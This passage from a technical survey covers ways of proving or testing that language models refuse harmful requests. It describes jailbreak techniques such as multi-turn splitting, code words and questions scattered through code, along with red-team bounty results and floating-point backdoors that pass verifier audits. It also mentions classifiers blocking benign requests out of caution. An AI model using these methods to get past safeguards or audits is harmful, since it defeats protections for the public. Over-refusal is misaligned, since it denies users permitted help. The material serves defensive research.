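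The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies, while a deployed system uses only a random sample of them. If an attack reduces the share of all copies that refuse to 51%, the ideal vote still results in refusal, but a vote over 101 random copies would not about 42% of the time. The certificate therefore establishes, with 99.9% confidence, only that no change within the radius can flip the ideal vote.

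### Disrupting and repairing the prompt

Garbled or incomplete prompts can confuse a model because it saw little text like that in training. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore repair each altered copy before the model reads it, for example by correcting its spelling or by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the success rates of three types of attack, and the last gives the model's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

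| Defence | Optimised gibberish | Persuasive rewriting | Mixed strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Disrupt and repair | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

The repair step preserves most of the model's usefulness, while the two older methods cut it almost in half. Erase-and-check reduces usefulness far more on these instructions than on the simple harmless prompts that Kumar and colleagues used. The 10.3% of gibberish attacks that got past it don't contradict its guarantee, because the filter may have missed the original request or the addition may have been longer than d.

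The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. If each of N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

then the vote ends in a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε. To limit failures to 5% with ten copies, for example, each copy has to lead to a refusal at least 88.7% of the time. This is a true statement about votes, but nobody knows the refusal probability for an attack that hasn't happened yet. The theorem gives no certified radius, and for the 38% of mixed-strategy attacks that succeeded, its condition presumably didn't hold.

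Lin and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that the refusal probability rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change. It does not guarantee that the function rises. The assumption would have to come from measurements, as it does for Kumarappan and Mehrotra.

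Ten copies increase the average running time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds. A faster version with two copies takes 1.6 seconds and is a useful defence, since at most 1% of gibberish attacks on Llama 2 succeeded against it. But it has no guarantee, because with two copies the theorem would require a refusal probability of about 1.37 to limit failures to 5%, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Paraphrases, translations and conversations

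Erase-and-check and certified radii both count tokens, which is a poor measure of meaning. A translated request can share no tokens with the original, and a paraphrase may share only a few. An attacker can also split a request across several messages that each look harmless, so that no message contains the original request. Erase-and-check then can't recover the original by removing tokens. The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

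A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem. If an attacker may replace every token in a 20-token request, the class contains every 20-token prompt, and a system would have to refuse them all, including the harmless ones, to satisfy the guarantee. A class limited to paraphrases of the request would have to depend on meaning, which brings back the problem of defining a harmful request.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their 100 attack prompts came from public sources and used fluent language, such as role-play or a goal spread over several messages. None was tuned to beat a particular defence. The success rate against erase-and-check was identical however many tokens the software removed. Random character changes, as in SmoothLLM, could make attacks more successful.

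Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm over a conversation and stops the conversation once the total passes a threshold. A theorem guarantees that this rule detects a change as quickly as possible, provided that the evidence rises on average once the attack begins. The evidence doesn't rise when each message looks harmless, and the monitor didn't trigger in 87.9% of the successful attacks. They conclude that the theorems hold only under conditions that ordinary language can violate.

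### A bound for every prompt

Checking the response instead of the prompt avoids the question of how attackers word their prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. They train a second, much smaller model only on text from that domain. The software shows the main model's response only if the small model also gives it a reasonably high probability.

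Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives response y to prompt x. Let G(y) be the probability that the small model gives to the same response without seeing the prompt. For a response of n tokens and a chosen threshold c, the software accepts y only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2ᶜⁿ × G(y).

Otherwise, the main model tries again, and after T rejected attempts the software prints a refusal. In any one attempt, the main model writes y with probability L(y | x). If the software rejects y, the user never sees it. If it accepts y, this probability is at most 2ᶜⁿ × G(y). Adding up T attempts gives

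P(the user sees y) ≤ T × 2ᶜⁿ × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt in every language, including a whole conversation.

Suppose c is 2, so the main model's probability may be up to four times the small model's for each token. If the main model gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.1 and the small model gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the answer passes. An answer about tax fraud with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 has a ratio of 10, so it is rejected. If the tax answer has ten tokens, the probability that the system prints it in a single attempt is at most 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, whatever the prompt. An attack that makes the main model more likely to write the answer only raises the ratio further above the threshold.

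Emde and colleagues built the medical chatbot with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a small model with 184 million parameters. They also built systems for Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 10% of suitable responses, at least 95% of the off-topic responses in each test set had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Stricter bounds make the system less useful. Getting a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic response in the medical test set meant rejecting 15% of suitable answers, and it lowered the score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered the score to 47.7%. Allowing more attempts (a larger T) recovers some of the rejected answers, but it takes more computation and raises the bound in proportion to T.

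Each bound applies to one exact response, while a harmful answer has a huge number of possible wordings. If a text has 40 places where either of two words would do, there are about 10¹² versions of it. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ for each, the bounds add up to about 110, which says nothing about a probability. More generally, adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses of n tokens gives

T × 2ᶜⁿ × G(all forbidden responses of n tokens).

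With c at 2 and 100 tokens, the factor 2ᶜⁿ is about 10⁶⁰. The small model would have to give the forbidden responses a combined probability below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the bound on their total probability to fall below 1. A threshold that doesn't grow with length would avoid this factor, but the gap between the two models also grows with length for good answers, so the software would reject nearly all long good answers. Emde and colleagues call the total intractable and instead certify the worst single response in a test set.

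The small model's scores also depend more on topic than on harm. Emde and colleagues say that their method probably can't align a model, because the small model may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It may assign dangerous medical advice as high a probability as good advice. Because it scores the answer without the prompt, it accepts "Once a year" both for a question about tax returns and for one about how often to shower. A general assistant has no narrow domain, so its developer would need a small model trained on every acceptable subject and on nothing harmful.

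*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the specialised model with a group of general ones. Like the work of Emde and colleagues, it builds on an earlier method for preventing copyright violations. The procedure compares the probabilities that several models assign to a response, and either outputs a response or abstains. If three models assign a harmful response probabilities of 0.2, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the average is about 0.07 but the median is 0.0001, so one unsafe model has little influence. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk stays close to that of the safest models in the group, even if the developer doesn't know which ones those are. However, the procedure will often abstain if the safe models have too few responses in common. And if most of the models share a weakness that makes a harmful response likely, the median probability of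 that response will also be high.

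## What training, red-teaming and sampling establish

Developers of deployed language models rely on refusal training, external filters and testing, not proofs, to prevent harmful answers. These methods work for models of any size and for ordinary language, but they give much less assurance than a proof would about prompts nobody has tried.

### Training a model to refuse

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists three common methods of safety training. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation takes two responses to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other, without a separate reward model. In best-of-N fine-tuning,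 the model generates N responses and is trained to imitate the highest-scoring one.

All three improve an average over the prompts used in training. Adversarial training makes those prompts harder by adding attacks. Ideally, it would choose the model's parameters to minimise

the average, over harmful requests x, of the largest loss that any attack on x can cause,

where the loss is high if the model complies. Nobody can search all 10⁹⁴ ways of adding up to 20 tokens, so in practice the training program uses the worst attack it can find.

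The loss on that attack can't be higher than the true worst-case loss, but it can be much lower. In the earlier two-neuron network that failed only near the ends of its input range, a search that missed those ends would find no failures for training to correct. A low loss on known attacks doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour on others. Trained models often resist new attacks that resemble old ones, but the evidence for this comes from further tests.

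### Training on a provable bound

Certified training replaces the search for attacks with bound propagation. For each training example,

loss on the attack found ≤ worst-case loss ≤ provable bound.

Adversarial training reduces the quantity on the left, and certified training reduces the one on the right. In certified training, the program computes a range for every output score, then combines the lowest possible score for the correct output with the highest possible scores for all the others. It trains the network on the loss for this combination. If the correct output still has the highest score in the combination, the network provably gives the right answer for every input in that example's input class.

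Training with interval bounds can reduce accuracy, because the network has to satisfy the bound and not just the property. Suppose the margin is 1.5 − w × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) for x between −1 and 1, and a larger w makes the network more useful by making it respond more strongly to its input. The lowest margin is 1.5 − w, so any w below 1.5 is safe. Interval bounds give only 1.5 − 2w, so training with them would push w below 0.75. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the pictures correctly. Early networks trained with interval bounds to withstand changes of 8/255 in every colour value classified only about half correctly.

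Nobody appears to have trained a generative language model this way. Training would start from bounds too loose to be useful, and the easiest way to tighten them would be to make the model's output barely depend on its prompt. The embedding gap would remain even if training succeeded.

### Does some prompt always work?

Safety training makes harmful responses rarer, but a softmax never makes them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an attacker can exploit whatever probability remains. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

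P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. The weight α is the probability of the bad source before the model has read anything, and training can make it tiny. But a prompt s is also evidence about which source is at work, so by Bayes' rule

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence the attacker writes is about 150 (e⁵) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After four sentences, the odds of the bad source are about 1 to 2. After five, they are about 72 to 1. If α were a billion times smaller, the attacker would need only about four more sentences.

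The theorem says that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave as badly as P₋, to within ε. Here β is the average gain in log odds per sentence, which is 5 in the example. A safety instruction at the start of the context makes the required prompt longer, roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. Choosing the best of n responses adds only log(n)/β sentences.

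This conclusion depends on three premises. The bad source must have a positive weight, the attacker's sentences must keep separating the two sources however long the prompt becomes, and P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt. The last premise is strong because it assumes that part of the model will never refuse. Wolf and colleagues say their result covers any behaviour with a non-zero probability "within the limits of this framework". Those limits matter because a model that writes a harmful sentence 0.1% of the time, whatever came before, has a non-zero probability of harm that no prompt can raise.

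To test whether real models resemble the mixture, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of P₋, since nobody can extract the two sources from a model. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original chat model, it began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. A safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times as high for the chat model as for the base model, so the researchers conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. The tests concerned disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, and it's unclear how far the results apply to detailed instructions for making a weapon.

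If a model meets the theorem's premises and contexts can be long enough, it will not refuse every harmful request in every context, so no sound verifier could prove that it does. A proof for shorter prompts would still be possible. The theorem does not cover separate software that blocks harmful text after the model writes it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented tests of such software are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guard classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in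 known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One classifier checks the prompt, and a second checks the response as the model generates it and can stop it at any token.

The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly every question in a field, because a non-expert would need many correct answers to build a weapon. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

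This was a good result for the prototype, but it still violated the property "refuses every forbidden request" many times. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions at that level of detail. Every question was answered in at least four reports, and one was answered in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because attackers often reworded the question into something innocent or padded the answer. The prototype was also unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

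A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% was for a model with ordinary safety training, so that training did little against these attacks. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, safety training reduced the success rate only from 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

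Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Over the last two days, four participants got through all eight, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, help that real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have updated them in response to attacks.

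### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A classifier that sees only the response may then fail to flag it. These tricks make the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

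Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. To save computation, they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already calculates internally. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger exchange classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

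The table compares four systems. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table gives computing cost relative to the older design.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk failures | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
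| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds only roughly 1% to computation for Claude Opus 4.0, which is a large saving. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that design is about a third.

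An average over all traffic also doesn't show how refusals are distributed. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, which may mostly affect people who work in sensitive fields. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign requests that the cybersecurity classifiers on its later model Claude Fable 5 block out of caution. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology.

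The results support the claim that universal jailbreaks have become much harder to find, but not that none exist. No participant in the bounty programme found one for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In February 2026, it introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

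### What a random sample proves

Red-teaming gives no number for the risk that remains, but random sampling does. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently from a fixed source, runs the system once on each and counts k failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing at most k failures is

the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over all i from 0 to k.

The upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. At higher rates, that probability is even lower. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. Each end is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time.

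With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 1,000 prompts, this gives an interval from 0 to 0.37%. A single failure would change it to 0.003% to 0.56%. The calculation assumes only that the draws are independent and the failure rate stays the same, so it applies equally to a small classifier and the largest commercial model.

At a failure rate of 0.37%, a million requests from the same source would produce about 3,700 failures. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need to test about 3.7 million prompts without a failure. A system that failed at that rate would still have only a 37% chance of handling a million requests without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is at least 99% would take about 370 million tests without a failure. These figures also depend on the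 judge that labels the responses, whose error rate may well exceed one in a million.

The method also gives a check on the red-teaming counts, though only a rough one, because attackers learn from earlier attempts and their queries aren't independent. The new design's one failure in 198,000 queries gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand. The older design's 13 failures in 695,000 give 0.010 to 0.032. If both systems had the same failure rate, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. The tests also used different underlying models and, for some systems, different questions and rewards. The new design may well be more robust, but these counts are too small to establish it.

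### When an attacker chooses the prompt

The interval describes the average failure rate over the source, but an attacker doesn't have to draw prompts from there. Suppose a source contains a million equally likely prompts and the system always fails on exactly one of them. The failure rate is one in a million, and 1,000 random tests would miss that prompt 99.9% of the time. An attacker who finds it can succeed with it every time, and the interval would still be correct.

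More generally, let D(x) be the probability that the evaluator draws prompt x and Q(x) the probability that a user sends it. Then

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under D × the largest value of Q(x)/D(x).

If no prompt is more than ten times as common among users as in the test, a limit of 0.37% becomes 3.7%, which is a useful allowance for ordinary differences between test prompts and real traffic. Once some prompt is about 270 times as common, the limit reaches 100% and is uninformative. An attacker who always sends the same carefully chosen prompt far exceeds that ratio, because a random source would almost never have produced that prompt in the test.

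High failure rates are more informative than low ones. An attacker can draw from the same source as the evaluator, so if the failure rate is at least 24%, ten independent attempts have at least about a 94% chance of producing one or more successes. A low rate doesn't show how often an attacker who searches elsewhere would succeed.

### Programming a distribution of conversations

Anyone who reports such an interval has to say exactly where the prompts came from. Many evaluations spread this information over scripts that are hard to check or reuse. Lumos, a programming language by Chaudhary and colleagues, puts the source of prompts, the property and the statistical method in one short program.

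The property that a model gives no harmful response in three turns shows how this works. The program starts from the graph of related harmful questions described earlier and does the following:

1. It draws a path of three questions at random, one question at a time.
2. It sends the first question to the model, and then each later question together with the conversation so far.
3. A judge labels each of the three responses. The program records a success only if all three are safe.
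4. It repeats this n times from the same starting state and computes the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The runs have to be independent, so no tool may carry anything over from one run to the next. For example, a judge model needs a new session for each run, because memory of earlier conversations could influence its verdicts. Small changes to the program produce new properties, such as one in which the next question depends on the model's last answer.

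The user also chooses how likely each question is, and this choice can largely determine the result. If a model fails on 1% of the questions about one subject and 50% of those about another, the correct failure rate is 5.9% for a source that draws 90% of its questions from the first subject and 10% from the second, and 45.1% for a source with those proportions reversed.

Qwen-VL, which reads both images and text, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in simulated right turns in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER's bounds for each sampled prompt and found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private e-mail address under adversarial instructions. Both intervals establish that a model is unsafe, which is the conclusion that remains valid against an attacker.

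Statistical certification of this kind is one of the few methods that can establish anything about a whole conversation in ordinary language. Chaudhary and colleagues overstate its strength when they call it the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, since a procedure such as erase-and-check gives a guarantee for added text that is certain rather than statistical, whatever the size of the model.

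### The case for testing

Tests cover the system people use, including its filters and hidden instructions, and they use the kind of language attackers use. Existing proofs for large models are much narrower. Kezins and colleagues note that nobody before them had formally checked whether a guard classifier enforces its constitution, and their proofs cover only the classifier's last layer. A red-teamer who tries role-play, ciphers and translations covers a tiny but important share of possible prompts.

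Tests can also measure how much effort an attack takes, which a failed proof attempt doesn't reveal. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars. FAR.AI's software combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, and an attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same software would cost more than $14,000.

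These prices assume an attacker with little expertise. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety". But a price difference of more than a hundredfold is useful to a government or company choosing between models, and no current proof could have shown it.

Testing can also find faults outside the model. One apparent universal jailbreak reported to Sharma and colleagues resulted from a programming error. The classifier worked correctly, but users could receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged a response. A proof about the classifier's parameters would not have revealed the error, which was in the software that was supposed to act on the flag.

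## From the proved model to the running model

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula with exact real numbers. The program that answers users approximates this formula with rounded numbers, after other software has turned the user's text into tokens and added hidden instructions. A correct proof about the formula may therefore not hold for the program, even if both use the same parameters.

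### Rounding can change the first token

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest one. Suppose a refusal margin is the sum of four terms:

16 + 0.0000009 − 16 − 0.0000005.

The exact margin is 0.0000004, so "Sorry" scores highest. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds the first result down to 16. Subtracting 16 then leaves 0, and the last step gives −0.0000005, so a different token scores highest. Starting with 16 − 16 avoids this rounding error and gives the right sign.

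Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats, which are much coarser. In one common format, bfloat16, numbers just above 16 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 16.05 and 16.00 would both become 16.

The order of additions varies because graphics processors split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of requests the program handles together. In a busy service, the batch size changes with other users' traffic. Spreading a model over several processors can also change the order. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the sums in a small network between two processors, the computed bounds shifted by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Such shifts matter only if the margin is close to zero, but a single different token can change the rest of the response.

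### Networks that pass verification and then fail

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) appears to be the first paper to show that this gap can be exploited. Jia and Rinard took a trained network and searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

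Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. To show the difference, they hid backdoors in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One backdoor has a trigger that computes

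2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The result is 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, and 1 with 64-bit ones. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups, each on a backdoor that activates in the format the verifier wasn't using, and all ten missed it.

Other triggers respond to the order in which numbers are added. One adds 135 numbers whose exact sum is 15, but which give 0 when added from left to right. The table shows the network's accuracy with this trigger in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux.

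| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten set-ups detected this backdoor, but none detected the hardest one, which adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the sum is 0, which activates the backdoor. The backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments in the table. A trigger of intermediate difficulty activated in one of the eight, and six of the ten set-ups missed it.

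These networks are deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a unit that adds 1 to 2⁵³. The attack matters if different organisations supply and verify the model. A supplier who knows which hardware the auditor uses could pass the audit with a model that behaves differently once deployed.

### Covering every order of additions

The simplest remedy is to fix the precision and order of operations in the deployed program and have the verifier use the same ones. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds then cover the program's output. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

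If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and they show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce it. A verifier could avoid the search by using a standard result from numerical analysis. Whatever the order, adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of at most

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values).

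For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this error bound is about 0.024, which is small compared with a refusal margin of 1. But a transformer computes such sums in every layer, and the verifier has to carry each error through all the products and divisions that follow. This would further widen ranges that are already too loose to prove anything about a large model.

Rounding also affects guarantees that don't rely on analysing a network's parameters. The erase-and-check guarantee assumes that if a filter flagged a harmful request in testing, it will flag the same text again when the software recovers it by erasing the tokens an attacker added. If the request scored just above the threshold in testing, a different batch size could change the rounding and push the score below it.

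### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

When a tool in the annual verification competition submits a counterexample, the organisers may compute a slightly different output for it because of rounding. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a tolerance on the input changes the problem. Suppose the network is f(x) = 1.5x and the property is that the output is at most 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1. The property is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample, because the output is 1.500075. One tool could prove the property and another refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

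In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on that input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor, and counted the counterexample as correct if the output broke the property without any tolerance. If the output fell short of breaking it by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise tools that had reported a proof. This matters because one wrong answer cancels the points for 15 correct ones.

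Keeping the software fixed makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still get a different verdict in another environment.

### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs like any other program. For most competition problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this:

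- SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks that represent random 3-SAT formulas, built in much the same way as in the NP-hardness proof. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the designer knows which.
- SoundnessBench has 60 problems, many with a hidden counterexample that the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find. It can expose a verifier that wrongly reports "proved" in such cases.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers in the main track in 2026, as the table shows. A dash means the tool had no results on that benchmark.

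| Tool | All penalties | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench | safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 42 | – | 661 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 | 8 | 86 |
| nnenum | 58 | 0 | – | 54 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 0 | – | 0 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These totals combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof is much worse for a guarantee of refusal. A bug in the code that writes out counterexamples caused at least some of Agate's penalties, and Agate's developer has since fixed the bug. α,β-CROWN's penalty was on a problem for which no tool gave an accepted answer, so α,β-CROWN probably reported a violation with a counterexample that failed the check. NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench are more worrying, because other tools found a valid counterexample to each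 of those properties.

On safeNLP, the benchmark of robot questions and medical queries, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding violations in 662. NeuralSAT gave 963 accepted answers but lost more points from its 86 penalties than it earned from those answers.

A tool can also earn points for "proved" without a proof. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited the tool with 204 of them.

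Different tools may interpret the same specification differently. The competition's first specification language had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed in subtle ways. A new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and comes with parsers.

### Proofs that another program can check

Proof certificates such as Marabou's are the most direct remedy for verifier bugs, because a separate checker can repeat their arithmetic with exact fractions.

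A certificate can remain valid even if the verifier made rounding errors while searching for it. In the two-neuron example, one case required both x ≥ 1.5 and x ≤ 1. Suppose the verifier should multiply both constraints by 1 but records 0.999 for the second. Adding 1.5 − x ≤ 0 and 0.999(x − 1) ≤ 0 gives

0.501 − 0.001x ≤ 0,

so x would have to be at least 501. This still contradicts x ≤ 1, so the checker accepts the case. If a larger error had removed the contradiction, the checker would have rejected the certificate.

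The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. A certificate for a transformer would also have to justify every bound on a product or a softmax, so its checker would need to be more complicated.

With a certificate, nobody has to trust the verifier, but the proof is still about exact arithmetic. Even a network with the hardest backdoor could have a valid certificate, because the exact sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ is 512, so the backdoor is inactive in the mathematical network.

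### What changes after the proof

Developers also change their systems on purpose. The table shows whether a proof about the original model can survive six common changes.

| Change | What it alters | Can a margin absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | The order of additions | Yes, if it exceeds the largest possible rounding error |
| Quantisation | Every parameter, slightly | Only with a proved bound on the difference |
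| Tokeniser | The tokens that a text becomes | No, the proof must cover the new tokens |
| System prompt | The text before the user's message | No, unless the input class already includes the new prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, usually to change behaviour | Rarely, so the proof normally has to be redone |
| New model version | The parameters and often the architecture | No, it needs a new proof |

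Quantisation stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory. With 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so each weight can move by up to 0.004. A unit that adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1 could be off by 16, far more than a typical refusal margin. If the errors were independent and random, they would mostly cancel and usually total less than 0.3, but a proof has to cover the worst case. It makes more sense to quantise the model first and then verify the version that will run.

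A theorem about token sequences remains true under a new tokeniser, but it covers different texts. If a word that used to be one token becomes two, a prompt containing it may fall outside the verified class. For a finite list of prompts, a developer can run both tokenisers and redo the proof only for prompts whose tokens differ.

The system prompt is the hidden text that a developer places before the user's message. Some services insert the current date there, so a proof for one exact system prompt would no longer apply once the date changes. The developer could put a slot for the date into the input class, but covering a year of dates would make the class 365 times as large.

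To cover fine-tuning, a verifier can treat the parameters as ranges, as it does with inputs, and prove the property for every network within them. Ladner and colleagues list NNV as a tool that can handle such changes to a network's weights. The proof would still hold after fine-tuning if every parameter stayed in its range, but allowing billions of parameters to vary would make the bounds much looser. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also weaken refusal.

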